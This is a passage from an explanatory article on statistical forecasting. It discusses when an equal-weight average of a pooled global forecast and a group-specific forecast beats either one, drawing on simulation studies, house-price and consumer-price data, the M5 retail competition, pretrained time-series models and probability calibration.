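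Wang and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best everywhere. In panels with long records, their own does best in nonextreme cases and remains robust in extreme ones. Pick and Timmermann add, from the same simulations, that averaging with Mallows' criterion can work well when the predictors explain much of the variation in the outcome. When the predictors explain little or a moderate amount, Swamy's 1970 random-coefficient estimator, a form of partial pooling, does best.

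### Shrinking towards similar groups

Nibbering and Paap (2019), in *Panel Forecasting with Asymmetric Grouping*, question shrinking every group towards a single overall mean, which makes sense only if the groups have similar coefficients. Suppose half of the stores average 40 units and the other half 60, with ten weeks of records. Every store is then 10 units from the overall mean of 50, so even the best weight lowers the added error only from 4 to 3.85. Sorting the stores into two clusters and using each cluster's mean would remove nearly all of the added error.

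Clustering works less well when the clusters are close together. If the two types average 48 and 52, H and V are both 4, and equal weights add 2 to the mean squared error. Assigning each store to the nearer type puts about 16% of stores in the wrong cluster, where the forecast is off by 4 units, so clustering adds about 2.5 even if head office knows both means exactly. If the means are 47 and 53, clustering adds 2.4 and equal weights add 3.25. Clustering does better only when the types are more than about five units apart, which is two and a half times the typical error in a store's recorded average.

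Ordinary clustering is also symmetric: if store A's forecast uses store B's data, then B's forecast uses A's. Nibbering and Paap show why this can be a mistake. Suppose two stores have ten weeks of records each, true averages 2 units apart, and noise variances of 10 and 80. Using each store's own average adds an error of 1 for the first store and 8 for the second, while using a pooled average adds 3.25 for either. The noisy store's forecast should therefore use the steady store's data, but the steady store's forecast should use only its own. Unequal record lengths alone don't create this asymmetry, because Nibbering and Paap's formulas imply that pooling all the records from two equally noisy stores helps both or neither.

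Their method therefore chooses a separate set of donor groups for each forecast. For each candidate set, it leaves out one of the group's own observations at a time and predicts it from the remaining data, then selects the set with the smallest squared error. With 10 groups there are 512 possible sets for each forecast, and with 50 there are more than 500 trillion, so they developed approximations for larger panels. In forecasts of US firms' market leverage, asymmetric grouping had a lower MSFE than symmetric grouping with 10, 25 and 172 firms. When a group has very few observations, however, the set selected from hundreds can easily be one that predicted them well by chance.

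### Protecting the unusual group

Methods with a low average error can still forecast badly for a group far from the rest, such as a store whose true average is 10 units above the chain's. With ten weeks of records, the store's own forecast adds 4 to the MSFE. Equal weights add 26, and 25 of it is a quarter of the squared distance of 100. A weight fitted to the whole chain does no better because it is also one half here.

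*A Robust Method for Microforecasting and Estimation of Random Effects* (Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro, 2023) includes a scheme that minimizes the maximum *regret*, which is the extra error from using one method when another would have been better. A fixed weight below one on a group's own forecast cannot limit this regret, because the error grows without bound as the group moves away from the mean. According to Pick and Timmermann, the scheme uses each group's own history to set this weight, and regret is measured against the choice between a purely individual and a purely pooled forecast. They report that the scheme avoids poor performance even where those two forecasts differ greatly in accuracy.

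The protection helps most when a group's difference from the rest is too large to be chance. With ten weeks of records, a store's recorded average is typically off by 2 units. A recorded average 10 units above the chain's is therefore strong evidence of a real difference, and the store's forecast should keep most of that difference. A gap of 2 units could easily be chance, and a weight that responds to it brings back the estimation error that shrinkage was meant to reduce.

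## What do studies of panel data show?

The formulas so far assume that a forecaster knows how much the groups differ. Forecasters never know this with real data, but in simulations the researcher chooses the differences. Pesaran and colleagues ran simulations and then applied the same methods to US house prices and consumer prices. Their supplement adds results for the equal-weight average of the global and group-specific forecasts.

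### Simulated groups

The simulations used 100 groups with records of 20, 50 or 100 periods, and each setting was repeated 10,000 times. A group's outcome depends on its baseline, its own previous value, one other predictor and noise. In the low-heterogeneity setting, only the baselines differ between groups. In the medium setting, the effects of the previous value and the other predictor differ too. In the high setting, the range of the previous value's effect is twice as wide as in the medium setting, and the variances of the baselines and of the other predictor's effect are twice as large.

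The table shows the results when the predictors are one standard deviation from their means. Each entry is the method's MSFE divided by that of the group-specific models, so values below 1 are improvements. The fitted weight is the single weight that all groups share, and the "oracle" applies the same formula to the true parameters instead of estimates.

| Differences | Periods | Global | Fitted weight | Oracle weight | Equal weights |
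|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.744 | 0.806 | 0.712 | 0.744 |
| Low | 50 | 0.997 | 0.948 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Low | 100 | 1.065 | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.989 |
| Medium | 20 | 0.867 | 0.832 | 0.771 | 0.773 |
| Medium | 50 | 1.163 | 0.964 | 0.966 | 0.974 |
| Medium | 100 | 1.243 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 1.032 |
| High | 20 | 1.049 | 0.855 | 0.861 | 0.806 |
| High | 50 | 1.455 | 0.975 | 0.991 | 1.042 |
| High | 100 | 1.572 | 0.995 | 1.002 | 1.113 |

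With large differences and 20 periods, the global model is 5% worse than the group-specific models, but combining the two with a fitted weight is 14.5% better. The two models are about equally accurate in this case and make different mistakes. With 100 periods, the global model is 57% worse, and the fitted combination only matches the group-specific models (0.995) because it gives them nearly all the weight. The equal-weight average can't adapt this way and is 11% worse than the group-specific models.

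With 20 periods, however, equal weights beat the fitted weight by 6% to 8% in all three settings. They also did better in eight of the nine settings with the predictors at their means, and tied in the ninth. Overall, equal weights had the lower MSFE in 12 of the 18 settings. Pesaran and colleagues conclude that their fitted weight is more accurate than equal weights and more robust to heterogeneity. Their tables support the robustness claim, since the fitted combination was never worse than the group-specific models and equal weights were worse in three settings. The accuracy claim holds only for long records with sizeable differences.

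Knowing the true parameters did not guarantee a good weight. With large differences and 20 periods, equal weights beat the oracle, 0.806 to 0.861, which could not happen if the oracle's weight were truly optimal. With 1,000 groups the oracle did worse still, and for the two longer records it lost to the group-specific models by 13% and 16%. A possible reason is that the formula for the weight relies on approximations, which may fail when some groups' deviations take a very long time to fade.

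No other method was best in every case. When only the baselines differed, a random-effects model, which gives all groups the same responses, did slightly better than equal weights with 20 periods (0.733). With large differences, it was 27% worse than the group-specific models, and a separate weight for each group did best (0.786). Empirical Bayes, which shrinks each coefficient by its own amount, was never worse than the group-specific models. The results for equal weights changed only slightly when the coefficients were correlated with the predictors or when the number of groups was raised to 1,000.

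### Does the one-third-to-three rule predict these results?

According to the rule, the average beats both models when H is between V/3 and 3V. The simulations allow a fair test because we can calculate H and V without looking at the equal-weight results.

With 100 groups, the global model's MSFE hardly depends on the length of the records, so changes in its ratio to the group-specific models' MSFE come almost entirely from the group-specific models. In the high setting, the ratio is 1.455 with 50 periods and 1.572 with 100, so the group-specific MSFE must be 8% larger with 50 periods. If the group-specific MSFE at 100 periods is scaled to 1 and doubling the record halves V, then V is 0.08 with 100 periods and 0.16 with 50, the outcome noise is 0.92, and H is 0.65. The ratio at 20 periods gives a V of 0.58. The predicted MSFE of the average is the noise plus (H + V)/4.

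| Differences | Periods | H/V | Equal weights, predicted | Equal weights, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Low | 50 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Low | 100 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 20 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 50 | 2.3 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Medium | 100 | 4.5 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| High | 20 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| High | 50 | 4.1 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| High | 100 | 8.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

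The predictions are all within 0.02 of the simulated values. The average beat both models in the five settings where H/V is between one third and three, and lost to the group-specific models in the three where H/V is above three. In the remaining setting, where H/V is 0.27, the rule predicts that the average will lose narrowly to the global model, but the two tied. These results are good evidence for the rule, particularly since the global and group-specific models use past outcomes as predictors, which makes their added errors correlated. The rule does not account for this correlation, which evidently mattered little here.

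In the same calculation, H also depends on the predictors. With large differences between groups, H is about 0.03 when the predictors are at their means and 0.65 when they are one standard deviation away. This is probably because the global model uses each group's previous value, which contains most of the relevant information about the group when it is at the group's normal level. With the predictors at their means, the global model beats the group-specific models at every record length, even though the groups' coefficients differ just as much.

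### House prices and consumer prices

In the house-price data, Pesaran and colleagues forecast real house-price growth one quarter ahead for 362 US metropolitan areas from 1991 to early 2023, which gives 128 forecasts per area. The predictors are the previous quarter's growth in the area, in other areas within 100 miles, in the region and in the country. The second data set covers 187 components of the US consumer price index, with up to 599 monthly forecasts for each. Its predictors include the component's own inflation one, two and twelve months earlier. For both data sets, they refitted every model to the latest 60 observations before each forecast.

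For each method, the table gives its average MSFE relative to the group-specific models, the share of series on which it beats them, and the share on which it is the worst of the 13 methods in the supplement.

| Method | House prices: MSFE ratio | Improved | Worst | Consumer prices: MSFE ratio | Improved | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-specific | 1 | – | 56% | 1 | – | 43% |
| Global | 0.920 | 61% | 16% | 0.878 | 44% | 40% |
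| Fixed effects | 0.936 | 59% | 25% | 0.883 | 51% | 17% |
| One fitted weight | 0.920 | 94% | 0% | 0.930 | 73% | 0% |
| A weight for each series | 0.921 | 94% | 1% | 0.897 | 97% | 0% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.901 | 94% | 0% | 0.892 | 98% | 0% |
| Equal weights | 0.878 | 91% | 0% | 0.895 | 80% | 0% |

For house prices, equal weights had the lowest average MSFE of all 13 methods. Applied to the MSFEs of the two models and of their average, the general formula for combining two forecasts gives a best fixed weight of 0.38 on an area's own forecast. That weight would have lowered the ratio only from 0.878 to 0.873.

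The fitted weight did much worse, with a ratio of 0.920. A fixed weight of about 0.76 on the area's own forecast would have done equally badly, so the estimated weights on the group-specific models were probably too high. Part of the shortfall could come from the formula for H, which includes estimation error in its measure of heterogeneity. That mistake alone would turn a weight of 0.38 into one of about 0.62 and raise the ratio to 0.892, which accounts for a little less than half of the shortfall. The weights also varied from quarter to quarter, which would add error.

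For consumer prices, equal weights again beat the single fitted weight and came close to empirical Bayes, but the global model alone had a lower average MSFE than any of them. The best fixed weight on the component's own forecast would have been only 0.15. In theory, equal weights beat the global model only if this weight is above one quarter, so the result is consistent with the theory. This agreement is weaker evidence than the simulations, because the 0.15 was calculated from the equal-weight average's MSFE.

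The hierarchical Bayesian models had ratios from 0.908 to 0.978 for house prices and from 0.951 to 0.987 for consumer prices, depending on the prior. Even the best version did worse than equal weights in both applications.

### Lower average error, but fewer series improved

For consumer prices, the global model has a lower average MSFE than the combination with one fitted weight (0.878 against 0.930), but it improves forecasts for only 44% of the series, compared with 73% for the combination. It is also the worst of the 13 methods on 40% of the series.

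Both measures are correct, but they weight the series differently. Pesaran and colleagues average the MSFE over all series, then divide by the average for the group-specific models. A series whose inflation swings widely has a large MSFE under any method, so it counts for much more than a steady one. The share of series improved gives every series equal weight, regardless of the size of its gain.

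A global model should also help the volatile series most. Forecasts of a noisy series lose a lot of accuracy when the model is fitted to only 60 months, and the global model removes that loss. The global model may also suit the volatile series better than the steady ones, because series with large swings dominate a global regression.

This can produce conflicting results. Suppose eight components have steady prices, with a noise variance of 1, a V of 0.1 and an H of 0.2. Two have volatile prices, with a noise variance of 50, a V of 5 and an H of 0.5.

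| | Group-specific | Global | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFE of each steady series | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| MSFE of each volatile series | 55.0 | 50.5 | 51.4 |
| Average MSFE | 11.88 | 11.06 | 11.14 |
| Ratio of averages | 1 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Series improved | – | 20% | 100% |

The global model has the lowest average MSFE even though it makes eight of the ten forecasts worse. Equal weights improve all ten forecasts but have a slightly higher average MSFE. The ranking reverses if we calculate the ratio for each series and then average the ratios, which gives 1.06 for the global model and 0.97 for equal weights.

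This explanation is an inference, because Pesaran and colleagues do not discuss the conflict, but their results for different months support it. They report separate results for months in which a component's predicted inflation was close to its mean and months in which it was about one standard deviation away. The global model's ratio is 1.013 in the first set and 0.971 in the second, so its 12% gain over all months must come largely from the remaining months, probably those with more extreme predictions. The group-specific models' average MSFE is also much larger over all months (15.5) than in either set (10.5 and 11.3). A limited number of turbulent months therefore seems to dominate the average, just as volatile series do.

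Equal weights beat both models in each of those two sets, with ratios of 0.984 and 0.945, and did worse than the global model only when the remaining months were included. The rule holds throughout only if V grew faster than H in the turbulent months, which is plausible if components respond similarly to large shocks.

The rule also explains how a combination can improve forecasts for a series that the global model makes worse. For a single series, the global forecast beats the series' own model if H is below V, and the equal-weight average does so if H is below 3V. On this reading, H is below V for 44% of the consumer-price series, between V and 3V for 36%, and above 3V for the remaining 20%. The middle group gains from averaging but would lose from relying on the global model alone. For house prices, the shares are 61%, 30% and 9%. These figures are rough because chance determines the outcome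 of some close comparisons.

Chance can't explain the whole pattern, though. By the Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether a difference in accuracy is larger than chance would be likely to produce, the global model was significantly better than the component's own model for 35 consumer-price series and significantly worse for 60. Equal weights were significantly better for 79 and worse for 14, and empirical Bayes was significantly better for 134 and worse for none. In the house-price data, equal weights were significantly better for 158 areas and worse for none, but the areas went through the same national booms and busts, so these results are far from independent. The tests also compare each method only with the group-specific models, so they do not establish that equal weights are better than fitted ones.

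Whether average error or the share of series improved matters more depends on who the errors affect. A company concerned with total squared error across all its products should choose the method with the lowest average, even if it makes the forecasts for most products slightly worse. If a different person relies on each forecast, the share improved is more informative, although it doesn't measure the size of the gains. A weight that keeps the combination close to each group's own forecast can improve nearly every series slightly. In the house-price data, the combination with one fitted weight improved 94% of the series, more than equal weights did, but its average gain was 8%, compared with 12% for equal weights.

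### Earlier studies of demand and migration

Long before these results, economists had noticed that global models forecast surprisingly well. *To Pool or Not to Pool* (Baltagi, Griffin and Xiong, 2000) compared forecasts of cigarette demand from models with common coefficients and models whose coefficients differ between groups. In both, current demand depended on past demand. *Optimal forecasting with heterogeneous panels* (Trapani and Urga, 2009) summarizes this and several similar studies, including two of gasoline demand. The models with common coefficients forecast better than separate or shrinkage estimates at every horizon, even though statistical tests generally rejected equal coefficients. In a study of company investment by the same group of researchers, however, Bayesian shrinkage forecast best.

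Brücker and Siliverstovs (2006) made a similar comparison for migration between countries in *On the Estimation and Forecasting of International Migration*. Trapani and Urga count this study among those in which models with common coefficients did best, while Pesaran and colleagues report that fixed effects and shrinkage did best. The accounts differ partly because Trapani and Urga classify fixed effects as a model with common coefficients, since all countries share the same responses even though each has its own baseline.

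To find out why the studies differed, Trapani and Urga simulated panels with 5 to 50 periods and 10 to 50 groups, and compared 28 estimators. Eighteen used common coefficients, five were based on separate estimates for each group, and five used shrinkage. Trapani and Urga set the spread of the true coefficients (roughly their standard deviation) to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and forecast ten periods ahead, treating the future values of the other predictor as known.

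They measured accuracy with Theil's U, the square root of the total squared error divided by the square root of the total squared outcome. Lower values are better, and always predicting zero gives a value of 1. The table shows the best estimator of each kind in panels with little dependence between groups and no persistence in the noise.

| Periods and groups | Common, spread 0.1 | Shrinkage, spread 0.1 | Common, spread 0.9 | Separate, spread 0.9 | Shrinkage, spread 0.9 |
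|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 20 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 1.206 | unusable | 0.499 |
| 10 and 50 | 0.424 | 0.426 | 0.913 | 0.425 | 0.357 |
| 20 and 50 | 0.424 | 0.425 | 0.924 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

When the groups are similar, common coefficients forecast best, but their advantage over shrinkage is negligible with more than five periods. When the groups differ a lot, common coefficients do little better than predicting zero, and with five periods they do worse. Shrinkage is then clearly the best choice for short records. In squared error, it is about 30% better than separate estimates with ten periods, but only 2% better with 20.

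The theory predicts this narrowing gap, since V falls as records lengthen and leaves less for shrinkage to remove. Trapani and Urga, however, conclude that record length has little effect on which class of estimator forecasts best. The simulations of Pesaran and colleagues contradict this as a general claim. In all three of their settings, the global model was clearly ahead or nearly level with 20 periods but clearly behind with 100.

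A second finding is harder to reconcile with the formulas. Trapani and Urga report essentially the same results for a spread of 0.5 as for 0.1. H grows with the square of the spread, so it should be about 25 times larger at 0.5 than at 0.1, enough to change the ranking in many panels. The rule also does not cover their strongest exception, because it assumes independent groups. In that exception, large shocks common to all groups made shrinkage the most accurate class at almost any spread once records were longer than five periods.

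Trapani and Urga also estimated the spread in the earlier studies from the gap between the largest and smallest coefficients. They obtained 0.18 for the cigarette data and one of the gasoline data sets, 0.32 for the other gasoline data set, and 0.43 for migration. All are below 0.5, which fits the success of common coefficients in those studies. The true spreads are probably smaller, because estimation error widens the gaps between separate estimates. Trapani and Urga advise forecasters to estimate each group separately and choose common coefficients or shrinkage according to the standard deviation of the estimates. This advice is less reliable when records are short, because estimation error also inflates that standard deviation.

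None of these earlier comparisons included a plain average of the global and group-specific forecasts. They support the rule only indirectly, by showing that common coefficients forecast well when differences between groups are small relative to estimation error and poorly when those differences are large.

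## Does the result hold for machine-learning forecasters?

The global models considered so far can barely treat groups differently. Machine-learning forecasters such as neural networks can take a group's own history and characteristics as inputs and use them in complicated ways. This makes H smaller, so adding a group-specific model improves the forecast less.

### When the global model uses each store's history

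Take the chain with ten weeks of records per store, where H and V are both 4. Suppose head office has trained a global model on many similar stores, and its only input is a store's average over the ten recorded weeks. The linear formula with the smallest squared error is

forecast = 25 + 0.5 × the store's recorded average

A store that has averaged 56 gets a forecast of 53, which is the equal-weight average of 50 and 56. The global model has learned this combination from the data. If the stores had 40 weeks of records, it would learn to give the store's own average a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, which is again optimal.

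Averaging this forecast with the store's own makes it less accurate, because the average gives the store's record a weight of three quarters when the best weight is one half. The one-third-to-three rule no longer applies, since both forecasts use the same ten weeks and are affected by the same random variation in them. A global model that uses only the last four weeks falls in between. The table shows each forecast's MSFE in excess of the outcome noise.

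| Input to the global model | Global | Store | Equal-weight average | Best weight on the store model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Average of the last four weeks | 2.86 | 4.00 | 2.29 | 0.38 |
| Average of all ten weeks | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 0 |

The equal-weight average still beats both models when the global model uses only the last four weeks of the store's record and so misses some of the information in it. The store model adds no further information once the global model uses the full record.

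Other differences are harder to infer from past sales. A store next to a competitor may respond unusually strongly to price cuts, and a global model can capture this only if its inputs include that store's sales during earlier cuts. Head office could instead add each store's identity as an input. The model can then fit a separate response for every store, but it has to estimate that response from the store's own few weeks of data, which reintroduces V. The trade-off between H and V therefore remains even with a flexible global model, and how well the model balances the two depends on its inputs and training.

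### What the equivalence proof implies for limited data

Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that a single function can reproduce any set of local forecasts, but training may not find that function. For limited data they derive a second result, a bound on how much larger the error on new data can be than the error on the data used for fitting:

new error < fitting error + √((ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2NK))

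C is the number of functions the method can choose from, N is the number of observations per series, and K is the number of series. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the series are independent and the errors lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a forecaster has three candidate formulas. Choosing one for each of 200 stores means choosing among 3²⁰⁰ combinations, whereas a global method chooses one of the three for all stores. With ten weeks of data per store and a bound that holds with 95% probability, the last term is 0.24 for the local method and 0.03 for the global one. A global method could choose among 3²⁰⁰ functions before its bound became as loose as the local method's. This is the argument for complex global models, which can be far more complex than a model for one store because they are fitted to the data from all stores.

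The bound describes the worst case, so a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error. It also applies to the average over all series. For a single series, the local method has the smaller bound if both methods choose from the same functions, because it fits only that series.

Global models mostly did better in the experiments. On 617 monthly series from the M1 competition, a single linear formula with 25 past values as inputs beat the standard local methods, one of which needed about 1,600 parameters for the whole set. The local methods usually fitted past data better but lost more accuracy on new data, as we would expect if V is their main problem.

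A test on all 100,000 series of the later M4 competition shows how much the inputs matter. The series range from hourly to yearly and come from many fields. With only the last 12 values as inputs, a global linear model and a global neural network both did worse than the three local methods. Separate networks for each frequency beat two of the three. A single network for all the series beat all three when each series' frequency and other characteristics were added as inputs. The extra inputs let the network distinguish kinds of series that it had previously treated alike.

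These experiments do not show whether averaging still helps. Montero-Manso and Hyndman left combinations out of their local benchmarks because forecasters can combine global models too. A global model that beats every local model may still gain from averaging with one of them, as in the row with four weeks of memory.

### The M5 retail competition

The best-known example of averaging across levels of pooling is the winning entry in the M5 competition of 2020. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the task and the results. Teams forecast daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores for the next 28 days, a total of 30,490 series. The organizers scored the forecasts at 12 levels of aggregation, from each product in each store up to total sales. The score was a root mean squared error, scaled by the size of each series' past day-to-day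 changes and weighted by revenue. All 12 levels counted equally, so the product-store forecasts made up only one twelfth of the score.

The winner, an undergraduate named YeonJun Im, used LightGBM, a program that builds many decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. He fitted a recursive and a direct model to each store (10 stores), each category within a store (30) and each department within a store (70), for a total of 220 models. A recursive model forecasts one day ahead, then uses that forecast as an input for the next day. A direct model forecasts all 28 days without using its own forecasts as inputs. Six models therefore covered each product in each store, and Im averaged their forecasts with equal weights.

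Im's score of 0.520 (lower is better) was 22.4% below that of the best benchmark, which fitted exponential smoothing to each product in each store. The runner-up's score was 21.3% below the benchmark's. The second- and third-place entries also used equal weights, averaging 5 and 43 models respectively. Most of the improvement came from the aggregated series. For single products in single stores, Im's score was only about 3% better than the benchmark's.

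The result shows that an equal-weight average can win a large competition, but it does not directly test averaging a global and a group-specific forecast. None of the six models used data from all stores, and none was specific to one series. The models also differed in the data they used and how they produced forecasts, so the average could have gained from either difference.

Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, provide most of the evidence needed to separate the two. They reran Im's models for five successive 28-day periods, the last being the competition's test period. They also added recursive and direct models fitted to all 30,490 series. The table gives the mean score over the five periods, and lower scores are better.

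| Data used to fit each model | Product-store, recursive | Product-store, direct | All levels, recursive | All levels, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All series | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| One store | 0.837 | 0.856 | 0.618 | 0.664 |
| One category in a store | 0.841 | 0.859 | 0.586 | 0.695 |
| One department in a store | 0.844 | 0.862 | 0.577 | 0.735 |

Im's average of the six grouped models scored 0.841 at the product-store level and 0.584 over all levels.

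For single products in single stores, more pooling was better in both versions. We would expect this if the models had already learned the differences between stores and departments from their inputs, which included identifiers, prices and past sales. The average of the six did slightly worse than one recursive model fitted to everything. Smaller groups reduced the score over all levels for recursive models but increased it for direct ones. If smaller groups helped mainly by capturing real differences between departments, they should have helped both types of model.

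Averaging did help in another way. The six models' scores over all levels had a mean of 0.646, about 10% above the score of their averaged forecast. Recursive models did well in some periods and direct models in others, and the average avoided the worst results of either. Im mixed them for this reason, after finding in his own tests that the recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable.

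Ma and Fildes also averaged the two models fitted to all series, but report this average only after adjusting it to agree with forecasts for whole departments. It scored 0.838 at the product-store level, slightly better than Im's 0.841, without using any grouped models. The adjustment made each of the two models slightly worse on its own, so it does not explain the advantage. The M5 data therefore support averaging unstable models more than they support using groups to capture heterogeneity. Splitting the data can also help for reasons unrelated to real differences between series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman improved a global linear model for the M4's monthly series by dividing the series into ten groups at random.

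The competition's ranking is weak evidence. The direct model fitted to all series scored 0.510 in the test period, better than the winning entry, but 0.652 in the preceding four weeks. Ma and Fildes call the final rankings "somewhat of a lottery" and recommend that future competitions use several test periods.

### Pretrained models and local models

Since the M5, developers have trained global models on large collections of series from fields such as energy, retail and transport. A user can apply such a *pretrained model* to a new series without fitting anything. It is an extreme case of a global model because its training data may not include the new series or any other from the same field. A local model fitted to the series could therefore still improve the forecast.

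*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) is the closest recent test of the equal-weight average. Brini forecast how much the prices of 50 stocks, currencies and futures would fluctuate over horizons of one, five and 22 trading days. The local model, Log-HAR, is a small regression on an asset's volatility over the past day, week and month. Six of the nine pretrained models did not beat it at any horizon. Only the smallest, Tiny Time Mixers, beat it at all three, by 1.6% at the daily horizon.

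The equal-weight average of Tiny Time Mixers and Log-HAR matched the best single model. A procedure that discards models whose losses are significantly larger than the best model's kept the average for 98% to 100% of the assets, depending on the horizon. Brini attributes this to the two models' different errors. A forecaster who uses the average does not have to find the better model for each asset.

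This success depended on a good choice of pretrained model. At the daily horizon, the nine pretrained models had losses ranging from 1.6% below Log-HAR's to 53.5% above it, and averaging with the worst of them could have been much less useful. Brini also measured accuracy with a loss that penalizes low forecasts more than high ones, so the formulas for squared error apply only loosely. Part of the small pretrained model's advantage came from the general level of its forecasts, and at the daily and weekly horizons the advantage disappeared once Brini corrected the level of every model.

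Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, reach a less favorable conclusion about equal weights. They combined five pretrained models with a linear model fitted to the target series and updated every 200 time steps. The weights depended on both recent errors and errors over the whole history. Across nine data sets and three horizons, the combination beat the pretrained model in all 129 comparisons, reducing scaled absolute error by 0.1% to 52%. They report that a fixed weight of one half performed poorly.

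Their local model helps explain the difference from Brini's result. It forecasts from the last 520 values, so it has many coefficients and needs a lot of data, whereas Log-HAR has only a few coefficients. Early on, V is therefore likely to be large, and one half is likely to be too much weight on the local model. In an example with hourly data, the weight on the pretrained model fell over time for most series, as it should when V shrinks. For some series it stayed above one half, so no single fixed weight would have suited them all. The main results compare the combination only with the pretrained model, so it is unclear how often the linear model alone would have done as well.

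### When one of the forecasts fails

Many users cannot retrain the model they rely on, but they can use its past errors to correct its forecasts. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) leave a forecaster unchanged and add two corrections to its forecasts. They fit a static correction once, on the training data, and update an online correction as new outcomes arrive. Averaging the original forecast equally with the two corrected ones applies one third of each correction. These are corrections to one forecaster, not independent local models, but the question is still how much weight to give to what is learned from the local data.

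"Averaging a Global and a Group-Specific Forecast" tests four forecasters, two of them pretrained, on seven data sets. It also corrects the electricity demand forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European zones. The changes in MSFE below are relative to the original forecaster and cover the 28 pairs of forecaster and data set.

| Method | Pairs improved | Mean change | Worst change | Electricity zones improved |
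|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static correction alone | 28 | −2.24% | −0.09% | 4 of 7 |
| Equal weights | 24 | −1.54% | +9.06% | 4 of 7 |
| Learned weights | 25 | −3.99% | +0.15% | 7 of 7 |

Equal weights helped in most cases. In their worst case, they raised the MSFE by 9%, while the static correction alone lowered it by 7% and the online correction alone raised it by 65%. The MSFE of an average can't exceed the mean of its components' MSFEs, which limited the increase to 19% here. That limit rises with the error of the worst component, so equal weights could have done more harm if a correction had failed more badly.

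The learned weights shift away from a forecast as its errors accumulate. Before the test period, Kim and colleagues replay the updates on nearly 300 earlier forecasts for each benchmark series. Without this step, a version with only the original forecaster and the online correction started from equal weights and could not change them until the first outcomes were complete, 96 time steps later. In the case above, this version finished 5.8% worse than the original forecaster.

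The advantage of learned weights is much clearer here than the narrow one Montero-Manso and Scharth found for their trained combination of two networks, probably because some of the corrections were far worse than the forecasts they were meant to improve. When one component may be that bad, even a rough estimate of the weights is better than none. A more traditional rule, which weights each forecast by the inverse of its recent error, did better than equal weights but worse than the learned weights. It stayed close to equal weights in almost every case.

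The learned weights also offer only limited protection. Theory bounds their total loss relative to the best single component over a long run, but doesn't guarantee a small loss on any particular series. The worst change of 0.15% was observed in tests and is not a guaranteed limit. When Kim and colleagues added a third correction, based on the mean of recent errors, the average improvement across the electricity zones rose from 13.7% to 20.9%, but the forecasts for Denmark, already the most accurate of the seven, became 5% worse than the original forecasts.

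### Models on users' devices

The same choice arises when each group is a single user whose data must stay on their phone. In *federated learning*, each phone uses its own data to compute an update to a shared model, and a server averages the updates without receiving the data. Personalized versions also give each user a separate model.

One way to mix global and personal models is to train the personal models together, with a penalty of λ times each model's squared distance from the average of them all. In the simplest case, each model forecasts with a plain mean and minimizes its mean squared error plus the penalty. The user's own mean then gets a weight of 1/(1 + λ), and the average over all users gets the rest. Setting λ = 0 gives separate models, λ = 1 gives the equal-weight average, and a very large λ gives a single global model.

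Using one penalty for everyone has the same drawback as using one weight for old and new stores, because some users have years of data and others have a few days. Another difficulty, specific to neural networks, is that averaging the parameters of two accurate networks may produce a poor model, because networks can make similar predictions with very different parameters. Averaging their predictions avoids this, but the phone then has to run both.

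## What changes when the forecasts are probabilities or distributions?

Head office may want to know how likely a store is to run out of stock next week. The forecast is then a probability, and the outcome is 1 if the store runs out and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the store runs out and 0.09 if it doesn't.

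The Brier score is the MSFE for outcomes of 0 and 1, so the earlier results for squared error still hold, including the condition for an average to beat both of its components. Suppose stores run out in 30% of weeks on average, and their true probabilities have a variance of 0.01, so a typical store is about 10 percentage points above or below 30%. A forecaster who knew each store's true probability would still have a Brier score of 0.20. Forecasting 30% for every store adds H, which is 0.01 here. Forecasting each store's probability as the share of past weeks in which it ran out adds V, which is 0.20 divided by the number of weeks, or 0.01 after 20 weeks. At that point both models score 0.21 and their equal-weight average scores 0.205. The average beats both models when each store has 7 to 59 weeks of data.

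### Calibration

People who act on a probability also need it to be *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as predicted. For example, stores should run out in 40% of the weeks for which the forecast was 40%. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. The global forecast of 30% for every store is calibrated, but head office can't use it to decide where to send extra stock.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if more than one has a positive weight. The averaged probabilities are also too close to the event's overall rate.

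For example, suppose half of the stores are at high risk of running out and half at low risk, and half of the weeks are busy and half quiet. The global model uses only the kind of week, and forecasts a 40% chance of running out in busy weeks and 20% in quiet ones. The store model uses only the kind of store, and forecasts 40% for high-risk stores and 20% for low-risk ones. Both models are calibrated.

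| Store and week | Global | Store | Average | How often stores run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk store, quiet week | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Low-risk store, busy week | 40% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| High-risk store, quiet week | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| High-risk store, busy week | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% |

A busy week and a high-risk store each raise the probability of a shortage by 10 points, so together they should raise it by 20, but averaging the two models' forecasts raises it by only 10. Even so, the average has a better Brier score (0.195) than either model (0.20). Doubling the average's distance from 30% would make it calibrated and lower the score to 0.19.

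The same thing happens with any two calibrated forecasts. If we regress outcomes on a calibrated forecast, the slope is 1. For the average of two calibrated forecasts, the slope is
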